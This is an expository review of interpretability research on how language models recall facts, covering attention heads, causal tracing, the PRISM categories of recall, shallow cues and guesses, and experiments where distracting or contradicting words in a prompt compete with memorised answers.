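
For countries, removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1, which means the correct answer's typical probability fell from 60% to under 2%. For nutrients, the relation heads hardly mattered, so the average shares hide large differences between relations.

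Subject heads promote words associated with the subject even when the prompt is about something else. One of them promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". They can also promote incorrect words. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a head that supplies countries ranked "Swedish" and "Sweden" above "Danish".

The information a head reads from the relation sometimes depends on the subject. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" was the top word in the relation part of the layer 23 head. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation words from reading "The Colosseum", "Italy" fell to sixteenth. In Pythia-6.9b, one head read only from the relation words but still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. After the same kind of block, it promoted the same set of sports for every player.

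### Path patching and the final layer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested GPT-2 small on 225 prompts that combined 15 countries with 15 templates such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". They used *path patching*, which changes one component's output but lets the change reach the end of the model only along a chosen path. They replaced an attention head's output with its average over all the prompts and traced the effect along the direct path from the head to the final hidden state.

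Two attention heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, had the largest positive effects. Both mostly copy the country's name to the last token. Using the logit lens, Lv and colleagues found that the country was more probable than the capital after layer 9 but less probable after layer 10, and they attribute the switch mainly to layer 10's MLP. In this account, attention moves "France" to the last token and an MLP turns it into "Paris", whereas in Geva and colleagues' account, attention moves the attribute itself. The two accounts overlap, since the layer 9 head can also map some countries to their capitals.

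Every prompt in the average asks for a capital, so path patching would miss a head that promotes capital cities equally for all countries, but direct logit attribution would detect it.

Lv and colleagues changed the template from "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is". The same two heads remained important, but the country's probability after layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to about 5%, and the top word there was usually "located". Putting one solved example before the prompt removed the difference. In this case at least, the new wording seems to have indicated less clearly that a city's name should come next. Solved examples also helped BERT by indicating the type of answer in the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

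In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the correct capital's probability dropped sharply. Most heads in that layer attend to the first token of the prompt and add common words such as "and" or "a", and the MLP pushes the result toward a frequency-weighted average of the vocabulary. Lv and colleagues blocked this attention and subtracted the MLP's constant push, which raised the correct answer's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%. In Llama 2 7B, the last layer's MLP also suppressed the answer, but the attention heads in that layer promoted it.

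They call this an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism, reasoning that training heavily penalises confident wrong answers. This guess is plausible, though they could test the average-word explanation only in GPT-2 models. The drop may also be reasonable for ordinary text, where "The capital of France is" can continue with "not" or "a". If the suppression mainly favours such words over capitals, it can lower the correct answer's probability without changing which capital ranks highest. In that case, a low output probability is poor evidence that the earlier layers failed to retrieve the fact.

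### Relation components as a candidate source of prompt bias

A component that promotes a relation's likely answers regardless of the subject could produce prompt bias, but only if it promotes some of them more than others, which changes the odds between them. Adding the same amount to every city's score raises the odds of a city relative to a word like "the". This affects what type of answer the model gives but leaves the odds between any two cities unchanged.

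Suppose, with invented numbers, that the relation components in "[X] was born in" add 3.0 to London's score and 2.0 to Florence's, and that a composer's name adds 0.8 to Florence's and nothing to London's. London then scores higher, 3.0 to 2.8. If the relation components had added 2.5 to both, Florence would have scored higher by 0.8. For someone born in London, the same bias toward London would favour the correct answer.

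Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b promote some capitals more strongly than others, and that this pattern hardly changes with the country in the prompt. When they swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model's performance on the sport question didn't fall on average.

The MLPs are also biased towards particular answers, but not the same ones as the relation heads. After "England has the capital city of", the MLPs' combined output favours Budapest and Oslo, while London is the highest-ranked city for the most important relation head. The template's overall bias depends on the sum of all these contributions, so a strong bias in one head may not appear in the model's output.

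The correction by Xu and colleagues would remove a constant contribution from relation heads, but it would also remove one from any other component, so its success doesn't show that relation heads are the source of the bias.

No published study appears to have tested the idea directly, by removing relation heads and measuring the change in prompt bias. The removals by Chughtai and colleagues come close, but they measured only the correct answer's loss, which would also rise if the model no longer knew that it should name a country. Others have removed similar heads for different purposes:

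- *Paths Not Taken* (2025) removed the five most important English heads for each relation, and accuracy on questions in other languages fell.
- *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switched off heads in Llama 3.1 8B to study interference from another fact in the prompt.
- *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) removed the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation, in order to study dates.

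A test of prompt bias could use the same control as the study of dates. That study selects heads using one set of facts and measures the effect of removing them on another set. It then compares this effect with that of removing each of 20 random sets of heads from the same layers with similarly large outputs. For prompt bias, one would remove the relation heads while the subject is masked, then check whether the cities the template makes most likely lose probability relative to other cities. Repeating the removal with real subjects would show whether the model also gives those cities less often as wrong answers.

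*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* applies attention knockout to answers already sorted by whether they seem to come from recall, a name cue or the prompt.

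## Separating recall from name cues, prompt bias and guesses

Meng et al. and Geva et al. studied prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results may average over predictions based on recalled facts, name cues, prompt bias and lucky guesses. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström et al. (2024, revised 2025) sorted predictions by type before tracing them. They used their method, PRISM, to build separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because models differ in which facts they have stored and which answers a template makes likely.

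### Four kinds of prediction

PRISM has four categories. In *generic text*, the model continues a sentence without stating a fact. The other three are answers to factual prompts. A *guess* is an answer of the right type that the model has little basis for. A *shallow-cue* answer, which the paper calls "heuristics recall", comes from the form of the name or from the template. *Exact recall* means the same as in earlier sections.

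Three tests assign the kinds. The answer must have a valid type, so "the" fails as a country of citizenship. The model must also give it consistently, which means that it appears among the top three predictions for at least five of ParaRel's paraphrased templates. The third test looks for shallow cues with three filters:

- **Word overlap:** the answer matches part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".
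- **Name cue:** the answer is among the model's top ten completions of "[X] is a common name in the following country:" or the same sentence with "city".
- **Prompt bias:** the answer is among the top ten when "He", "She", "It" or a similar generic subject replaces the name.

A flag shows only that a cue was available, as with the name filter for LAMA-UHN. Saynova and colleagues therefore also use Wikipedia page views in 2019 as a rough measure of whether the model has memorised facts about a subject. They treat an average rate above 1,000 as a sign that the model probably has.

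| Kind | Subjects | Page-view rate | Templates with this answer in the top three | Cue filters | Correct answer required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | from Wikipedia sentences | not used | not used | not used | no |
| Guess | from LAMA | up to 1,000 | exactly one | not used | no |
| Shallow cue | invented | 0 | at least five | one type of cue found | no correct answer exists |
| Exact recall | from LAMA | above 1,000 | at least five | no cue found | yes |

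The aim was to collect clean examples, not to classify every prediction. An answer that appears for two, three or four templates belongs to no category. The generic prompts are the openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Doyle continued to exhibit miniatures until 1835, but by", where the article continues with "then". The factual prompts cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work. One fact can supply several prompts:

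| Kind | GPT-2 XL, prompts (facts) | Llama 2 7B, prompts (facts) | Llama 2 13B, prompts (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guess | 3,282 (3,181) | 2,917 (2,846) | 2,822 (2,220) |
| Shallow cue | 8,352 (1,868) | 8,414 (1,960) | 9,224 (2,062) |
| Exact recall | 1,322 (191) | 5,481 (580) | 5,995 (601) |

The agreement test is much stricter for some relations than for others. Birthplace has five templates, and an answer must appear for all of them to pass. Country of origin has 16, and an answer can pass even if it is missing for 11. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and expect small changes to make little difference.

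### Thomas Ong and Balo Windhair

GPT-2 XL completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore", a valid country that is among its top three predictions for all seven citizenship templates. "Singapore" doesn't overlap with the name, and it isn't among the model's top ten predictions for countries where "Thomas Ong" is a common name. It also isn't among the top ten completions of "He is a citizen of" or "She is a citizen of". Ong's page-view rate is 1,418 and the answer is correct, so PRISM classes it as exact recall.

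The model completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", which is among its top three completions for five of the seven templates. Windhair's name comes from a name generator and matches no entry in Wikidata, so there is no fact to recall. "Canada" doesn't overlap with the name, and the name filter doesn't flag it. But it is also among the top ten completions when a pronoun replaces the name, so PRISM classifies it as a shallow-cue answer caused by prompt bias.

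The Windhair answer certainly isn't recall. The Ong answer is less certain, because Ong is a common surname in Singapore. Poerner and colleagues' filter tests each part of a name separately, whereas PRISM inserts the whole name, so GPT-2 XL could associate "Ong" with Singapore and still not list Singapore as a place where "Thomas Ong" is common. Ong's page-view rate is also close to the threshold. At 900, PRISM would have discarded the prediction, since an answer that appears for seven templates can't count as a guess either.

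### An audit of the 1,209 facts

Saynova and colleagues also applied the filters to Knowns, the 1,209 facts that Meng and colleagues collected for causal tracing and Geva and colleagues reused for GPT-2 XL. The filters flagged 510 answers that may rest on shallow cues: 335 for prompt bias alone, 155 for a name cue alone and 20 for both. About 478 facts had no flag and a page-view rate above 1,000, which makes them the best candidates for exact recall. Some of these may still be guesses, because the agreement test needs several prompts per fact and Knowns has only one.

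| Page-view rate | Facts | Flagged for a cue | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 365 | 172 | 47% |
| Above 1,000 | 816 | 338 | 41% |

If the flags were a good guide to whether a model had guessed, they would be much more common among correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones. The difference is small, which suggests that many flagged answers about popular subjects are facts that GPT-2 XL had stored and could also have guessed. The name filter is especially broad, flagging 175 of the 205 facts about people it applies to, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%), partly because it checks ten predictions where Poerner and colleagues checked three.

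Letting GPT-2 XL write part of the prompt causes other problems. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", for which "French" counts as correct. Other prompts reveal the answer, such as one that ends in "the sport of ice", where "hockey" would follow almost any name.

Causal tracing provides a separate check on the prompt-bias flags. For each fact, the researchers corrupted the subject with noise and calculated the share of the answer's probability that was lost:

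$$\text{normalised total effect}=\frac{P(o)-P_*(o)}{P(o)}.$$

For 22 facts the effect was negative, meaning that corrupting the subject raised the answer's probability from its clean value, $P(o)$, to $P_*(o)$. The filters had flagged 18 of these for prompt bias and two for a name cue. One pattern was "[X] is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". Across all 1,209 facts, the rank correlation between the normalised total effect and the prompt-bias flag was −0.41, so answers flagged for prompt bias tended to depend less on the subject.

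This correlation is expected, because the filter and the noise both remove the subject. It shows that the flags are informative about these prompts, but it is only moderate. The effect was negative for 22 facts, and another 37 lost less than 40% of their probability. Even if the filters had flagged all 59 for prompt bias, at least 296 of the 355 facts with that flag must have lost 40% or more. The template may have helped with most of the 355, but the subject still contributed substantially.

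### Tracing each kind separately

The main experiment repeats causal tracing on 1,000 prompts of each kind. Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the size of the total effect so that high-probability predictions wouldn't dominate the average.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For generic text and guesses, the important activations were in late layers at the last token of the prompt. For answers based on shallow cues, no position was decisive, though the last subject token was more important than in generic text. Results for both Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

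This strengthens the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs help retrieve stored facts. If the peak were a side effect of adding noise to a name, it should also have appeared in generic text, which also begins with a name. The control is imperfect because the subject may have little influence on the next word when a sentence breaks off at "but by", which would leave less of an effect to trace.

Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 shallow-cue prompts and 330 guesses. The average effect again peaked in the middle layers, although two thirds of the prompts were of kinds that don't show this peak clearly on their own. A minority of prompts can produce such a peak if the rest have no strong peak elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect at a middle-layer site is 0.30 for exact recall and 0.05 for the rest. The average is about 0.13, which still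 stands out if the surrounding sites are near 0.05. The researchers don't claim that the peak reported by Meng and colleagues came from such a mixture, only that an average like theirs can't rule that out.

"Tracing Prompt Bias in the Factual Recall of Language Models by Causal Intervention" traced prompt bias and name cues separately in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Answers based on prompt bias depended more on the last token, and less on the last subject token, than answers based on name cues. This fits the idea that a template's influence doesn't have to pass through the subject's name, but a trace that corrupts only the subject can't locate that influence.

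Dividing by the total effect also makes the results least reliable for prompt bias, because the answer barely depends on the subject and the total effect is small. If an answer has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run and 0.39 in the corrupted run, and restoring an activation happens to raise it to 0.43, the normalised indirect effect is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. Saynova and colleagues limit values to between −1 and 1, so this accidental change would count as complete recovery.

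### Blocking attention to the subject

Saynova and colleagues used the same attention knockout settings as Geva and colleagues, with windows of nine layers. The table shows the approximate drops in the answer's probability that they report for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |
| Guess | 40% | 50% |
| Shallow cue | little or none | 20% |
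| Exact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |

Geva and colleagues found drops of up to 60% for the subject and 35% to 45% for the other words. Saynova and colleagues suggest that these figures average over exact recall and guesses. That is plausible for the subject, since 60% is halfway between the 80% and 40% that Saynova and colleagues found. The evidence is weaker for the other words, because their range for exact recall overlaps with the earlier 35% to 45%.

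The subject's position can't easily explain the differences between the kinds of prompt. Nearly all of these prompts begin with the subject, and blocking a prompt's first token can itself cause a large drop. But the subject also comes first in the generic and shallow-cue prompts, where blocking it did little.

Among the shallow-cue answers, blocking the subject clearly *raised* the probability of the prompt-biased ones. The name must therefore have been lowering the probability of the answer that the template favoured. With invented numbers, "has a citizenship of" might give Canada a probability of 0.20 for an unspecified person, and the name "Balo Windhair" might lower it to 0.15. Blocking the name would then bring it back towards 0.20. The 22 facts with a negative total effect show the same pattern under a different intervention.

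The result for name cues is harder to explain. If GPT-2 XL answers "Japan" because "Hirashima Hideyoshi" sounds Japanese, blocking the last token's attention to the name should greatly reduce the answer's probability, but the probability fell only slightly. The words after the name can also attend to it, so the cue may reach the last token through them, or in layers where attention wasn't blocked. Saynova and colleagues say the small changes need further analysis.

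They also used the logit lens to see which components' outputs at the last token already ranked the final answer first. For shallow-cue answers, these were mainly MLPs, with similar patterns for prompt bias and name cues. For exact recall, extraction rates were higher than Geva and colleagues had found. For guesses, the final answer was often among the top ten words in these outputs but seldom among the top three. The researchers suspect that late MLPs at the last token then raise it to the top.

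Part of the contrast between exact recall and prompt bias follows from how PRISM selects them. When a pronoun replaces the subject, a prompt-biased answer must be among the top ten and an exact-recall answer must not be, so exact recall has to depend heavily on the subject while prompt-biased answers can rank highly without it. The 80% drop and the rise for prompt bias therefore partly confirm that the filters work. The layers and components involved are more informative, because the filters use only the model's output.

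### Predicting the kind from the trace

If the kinds leave different traces, it should be possible to identify a prediction's kind from its trace. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this. Its input was the indirect effect in every layer at the first subject token, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. It saw 750 examples of each kind in training. On held-out examples its accuracy was 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, and the scores for Llama 2 were 0.78 (7B) and 0.74 (13B). Random guessing would score 0.25. The held-out results for GPT-2 XL were:

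| Actual kind | Predicted exact recall | Predicted shallow cue | Predicted guess | Predicted generic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Shallow cue | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
| Guess | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |
| Generic text | 2 | 11 | 10 | 227 |

The network recognised generic text most accurately, at 91%, compared with 67% for the three factual kinds. When it predicted exact recall, it was right in 180 of 225 cases (80%), but this rate would be lower in a sample where exact recall was rarer. Prompt bias and name cues shared one label, so the experiment doesn't show whether traces can be used to distinguish them.

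The GPT-2 XL score may be too high. The exact-recall examples come from 191 facts, with about seven paraphrases each, and the researchers don't report keeping all the paraphrases of a fact on the same side of the split. If they divided the prompts at random, the network could have recognised facts from its training set. The traces are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 1,000 prompts about 191 facts provide much less independent evidence than 1,000 different facts would. Llama 2's exact-recall sets, with 580 and 601 facts, are a better basis for general conclusions.

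### Unfamiliar subjects and shallow cues

PRISM's main weakness is that subject familiarity varies with the kind of prediction. Exact recall uses well-known subjects, guesses use obscure ones, and every shallow-cue prompt uses an invented one, so page views alone would separate the three perfectly. The middle-layer peak could therefore show that GPT-2 XL recognises the subject, whether or not it recalls the particular fact.

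In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used only real subjects and sorted wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as *associated* with the subject. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together.

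In Llama 3 8B, associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject had a similar effect on both. This similarity is useful evidence because the researchers hadn't used those states to assign the labels. They then tested how well signals separate correct answers from errors. Each score below is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

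| Signal | Errors associated with the subject | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views were almost as good as the internal signals at identifying errors with no strong link to the subject. A trace that looks like exact recall may therefore show only that the model has strong associations with a familiar subject. The study has the opposite limitation to PRISM, because it sorts errors by how much they depend on the subject but puts all correct answers in one group, including any that came from a name cue or the template.

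Name cues can also be hard to detect when the names are familiar. Wang, Dong and colleagues used their invented biographies to test methods for detecting made-up answers. Some of the methods worked well when surnames were unrelated to the attribute, but most failed when a surname determined the attribute with a probability of 0.9, including simple classifiers trained on hidden states. The same happened when the researchers taught invented biographies to SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text. PRISM's invented subjects had unusual names, which may have made shallow-cue answers easier for its classifier to recognise.

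Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on SimpleQA, estimating the strength of an association by how often the names in the question and answer appear in the same Wikipedia article. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors were barely better than chance when this overlap was highest. This supports the broader point that strong associations make errors harder to detect, but not a specific claim about name cues, because the test wasn't about surnames.

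*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, has a design that could help. For each of four types of subject, such as athletes and cities, it compares 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in the same question. The obscure names make it possible to distinguish subjects that don't exist from real ones the model has rarely or never encountered. The invented names are meant to match the famous ones in length, though with one tokenizer the invented athletes average 3.9 tokens and the famous ones 3.2. Length could matter in PRISM too, because some of the early processing at a subject may join its tokens into one name. But questions like "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" don't test whether a cue favours a particular answer, so the design would need prompts like PRISM's.

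Of the 816 audited facts with popular subjects, the filters flagged 338 and left 478 unflagged. Tracing these two groups separately, after matching them for relation and page views, would show how the traces differ when the model probably knows the subjects in both. Saynova and colleagues didn't report this comparison. The flagged group would still mix recalled facts with guesses, but invented names couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

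### Missed cues and differences in confidence

PRISM's invented subjects test the filters directly because GPT-2 XL can't have stored facts about them. Any consistent answer must therefore come from something other than exact recall. Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 such cases in which no filter detected a cue, compared with 8,352 in the shallow-cue set. The model associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, probably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. More than half of the missed cases, 938, were about capitals. The name filter applies only to people, so it can't detect when an invented town's name suggests a certain country.

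Similar cues can get into the exact-recall set. One of the paper's examples is "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Japan". Shibuya-kei is a style of music with a page-view rate of 5,933, so the model may well have stored the fact. But the name also sounds Japanese, and no filter checks for this, so the model could still have guessed the answer.

The type test also differs between the sets. For guesses, the prediction must be a correct answer to some LAMA fact with the same relation. For invented subjects, any capitalised word passes if the relation calls for a name, so "Hell" was accepted as a place of origin. Some predictions in the shallow-cue set may therefore be closer to generic text than to an attempt at a factual answer.

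The results also vary with the model's confidence. The main traces use the most probable predictions in each set. For GPT-2 XL, that means 1,000 of 1,322 exact-recall prompts but only 1,000 of 8,352 shallow-cue prompts, so the selection is much stricter for shallow cues. When the researchers traced the least probable predictions instead, the prompt's last token had larger effects. They had suggested that a strong peak there might indicate a lack of exact recall, but it could also indicate low confidence. Agreement across paraphrases doesn't remove this difference, and a better test would compare the kinds of prediction at similar probabilities.

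Newer models may also need another category. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that thinks before answering can infer a fact it hasn't stored. It might combine the fact that Oasis formed in Manchester with facts about the Boardwalk, a Manchester club that hosted early gigs by new bands. If the answer were correct, consistent across paraphrases and free of detectable cues, PRISM would count it as exact recall.

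## When the prompt supplies a competing answer

BERT-large correctly completes "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" with Moscow, giving it a probability of about 30%, against 20% for Kiev. Putting "Kiev?" in front of the sentence raises Kiev to nearly 100% and lowers Moscow to about 0.2%. The pull toward Kiev comes from an added word rather than the template, so this isn't quite prompt bias. The cause is unusually clear because that word is the only change to the prompt, and the resulting change in the output is the word's total effect.

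### One irrelevant word

The Alexine example comes from Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They call the added word a *misprime*, after experiments in psychology in which one word influences the response to the next. They took only LAMA questions that BERT-large answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%, and they chose the added word in four ways. For "Munich is located in ___", these were:

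- a random word ("Dinosaurs?")
- the correct answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?")
- a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly, but with a probability at least 30% below the correct answer's ("Prussia?")
- the same highly ranked answer, followed by 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know."

The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for the five largest groups of facts.

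| Questions | Facts | Random word | Answer to another question | BERT's own wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, many subjects per object | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, several partners on both sides | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| T-REx, one subject per object | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
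| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

The more plausible the added word already was, the more it reduced recall. The loss was smallest for one-to-one relations such as capitals, where BERT-large scores best, and almost total for birthplaces, where the model scores poorly.

Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT answers such questions by something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recalling facts, which is a stronger claim than their data support. A model that had stored Alexine's birthplace but also tended to repeat recent words could fail in the same way, so the experiment shows a strong competing influence but doesn't show that the fact is missing. Repeating a recent word is also a reasonable guess in ordinary text, where a word that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again.

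*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in newer models, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and named it *contextual entrainment*. Putting a single random word such as "Promotion" in the prompt could make the model 10 to 100 times as likely to give that word as its answer. But the word's probability usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so it would rarely become the top answer even after that increase. A low starting probability would also explain why "Dinosaurs?" did BERT much less harm than "Prussia?".

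Irrelevant context can even help a model recall the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about the language of Russia preceded the prompt, "Spanish" was among its top answers, presumably because the sentence showed that the answer should be the name of a language.

Niu and colleagues then searched Llama 3.1 8B for attention heads that produce the effect. When they switched off 36 of its 1,024 heads for questions about capitals, the distracting word's average rank fell from about 38th to 1,290th. Without the distracting sentence, its average rank was 1,757th. The correct capital ranked first in all these conditions, so in this test the distracting sentence changed the probabilities but not the answer.

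They found a different set of heads for each relation and concluded that the heads are specific to relations. Later evidence suggests that many are shared. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* searched the same model on 19 types of relation, using true facts about other subjects as distractors. On average, switching off 80 heads found on a mixture of relations restored 1.46 times the lost gap between the correct and distracting answers, compared with 1.40 times for heads found on the tested relation alone. Values above 1 mean that the gap ended up wider than before the distraction. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, also found shared heads, which made up 2% to 4% of the total. They report that, across 26 models, a sentence in the prompt becomes more probable as a response even when it is false, though the effect is weaker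 in larger models.

### A statement that contradicts a memorised capital

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts that assert a wrong answer, whereas a misprime only mentions one. Each of their 62,992 prompts states a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for that country's capital. They let GPT-2 and Pythia models write a sentence and checked whether it contained the stated answer (London in this example) or the memorised one (Warsaw).

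Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the city stated in the prompt 26% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it only repeated the country's name. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorised answer more often. Memorised answers were also more common for countries that appear often in the Pile, Pythia's training text. A frequently mentioned false capital, such as Beijing, replaced the memorised answer less often than an obscure one, such as Palikir.

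*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models when a prompt calls for both the context and the model's stored knowledge. Each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the context by 31% to 40%.

### When following the prompt is an error

"Kiev?" carries no information about Alexine, so a model that changes its answer because of it is making a mistake. A model should also keep to what it has memorised when someone plants a false statement in a document to mislead it. But a prompt can be more up to date than the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow a prompt that reports the result. A model should also accept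 a false capital if the user is setting up a hypothetical.

The prompts about Poland and London don't indicate which of these situations applies, so the share of stated answers measures a tendency, not an error rate. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) decide in advance which answer counts as correct. They use the memorised answer for six sets of facts with misleading contexts, and the stated answer for separate tests where the model is supposed to follow the context.

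### Scaling single attention heads

Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find heads that favour either answer, comparing how much each head contributed to the scores of "London" and "Warsaw". They examined 200 prompts, split evenly between those that had produced each kind of answer. From the candidates, they picked the head that, when scaled, changed the most answers in the intended direction. In Pythia-1.4b this gave a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

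Multiplying the memory head's value vector, and so its output, by −0.7 raised stated answers from 26% to 86% over all the prompts and reduced memorised ones from 43% to 4%. It also removed the influence of word frequency. Increasing memorised answers was much harder, since amplifying the memory head raised them only to 50%. Amplifying the in-context head added about 12 percentage points to the stated answers and left the influence of frequency in place.

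It is tempting to read this as a switch between memory and context, but several details count against that:

- A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's output, giving it a value that neither answer normally involves. The result shows what the head can do, and not how much of the ordinary choice passes through it.
- The form of the answers changed too. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name, and afterwards 57,440 did. The model may have started copying the whole preceding sentence, city included.
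- The head's weights mostly promote geographical words. On CounterFact's more varied facts, the same scaling made stated and memorised answers *both* rarer.
- Another head, in layer 11, had a similar effect when scaled but showed no such clear link to geography.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) also divides heads into memory heads and context heads, and reports that removing them works across models and relations. Li and colleagues found that the roles can reverse. In Gemma-2b, removing any one of four heads raised the probability of a false capital stated in one sentence. When a persuasive paragraph supported the false capital, removing two of the same heads lowered its probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. Combining interventions was also unreliable. With the persuasive paragraph, the three best interventions together raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to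 0.24, but the ten best raised it only to 0.14.

The findings also depend on the model. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traced how recalling a fact competes with repeating a false one from the prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the first paper's specialised attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B.

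Farahani and Johansson (2024) ran an experiment closer to causal mediation analysis in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*. They studied ATLAS, a model built to answer questions from retrieved text, using questions that it also answers correctly without the text. They replaced the true answer in the text with a false one and measured the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Patching activations between the runs with the original and altered text gives natural indirect effects, because the patched values are ones the model itself produces.

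Nearly all of the indirect effect came from the positions of the replaced answer. MLPs in the middle layers carried more of it than attention did, so a search limited to attention heads could miss part of the copying mechanism, at least in this type of model. Next, the researchers kept the false answer and added noise to the subject or relation words in the text. Noise in either place affected copying by a similar amount, which suggests that these words help determine whether the model treats the text as relevant.

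Their examples show how loose that test of relevance can be. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS output "Milan" after the claim that Milan is the capital of Sweden, and "Stockholm" after the claim that Milan is the capital of Italy. But it also output "Milan", with a probability of 0.98, after a claim only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

### Thirty-one models and six relations

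Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and added five relations. The table shows how often the models gave the memorised answer and how that rate correlated with model size. The last three columns give the average percentage-point change after *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

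| Relation | Memorised answers (%) | Correlation with size | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 30 | 0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 22 | 0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book's author | 18 | 0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | 7 | 0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founder | 7 | 0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
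| Official language | 58 | 0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

The size trend held for all six relations when the researchers pooled the models, though not within every family. Part of the trend reflects larger models' ability to recall more facts rather than a preference for memory. When the prompt contained no conflicting statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly, so they had no usable memory for the prompt to compete with. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test because models above about 1.4 billion parameters could usually recall the answers.

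Post-training had no consistent effect, making memorised answers rarer in Qwen3 and more common in Ministral-3 Instruct. All the models received plain text without their usual chat formatting and could write only ten tokens, too few for the reasoning models to reason.

The frequency trend was clear in 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store even rare countries well, or that the study's general word counts may poorly reflect the real training data. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B may be that it gave the memorised capital at most 2.4% of the time in any frequency band, which leaves almost no room for a trend. This can't explain the base version, which gave it 21% to 32% of the time and still showed no trend.

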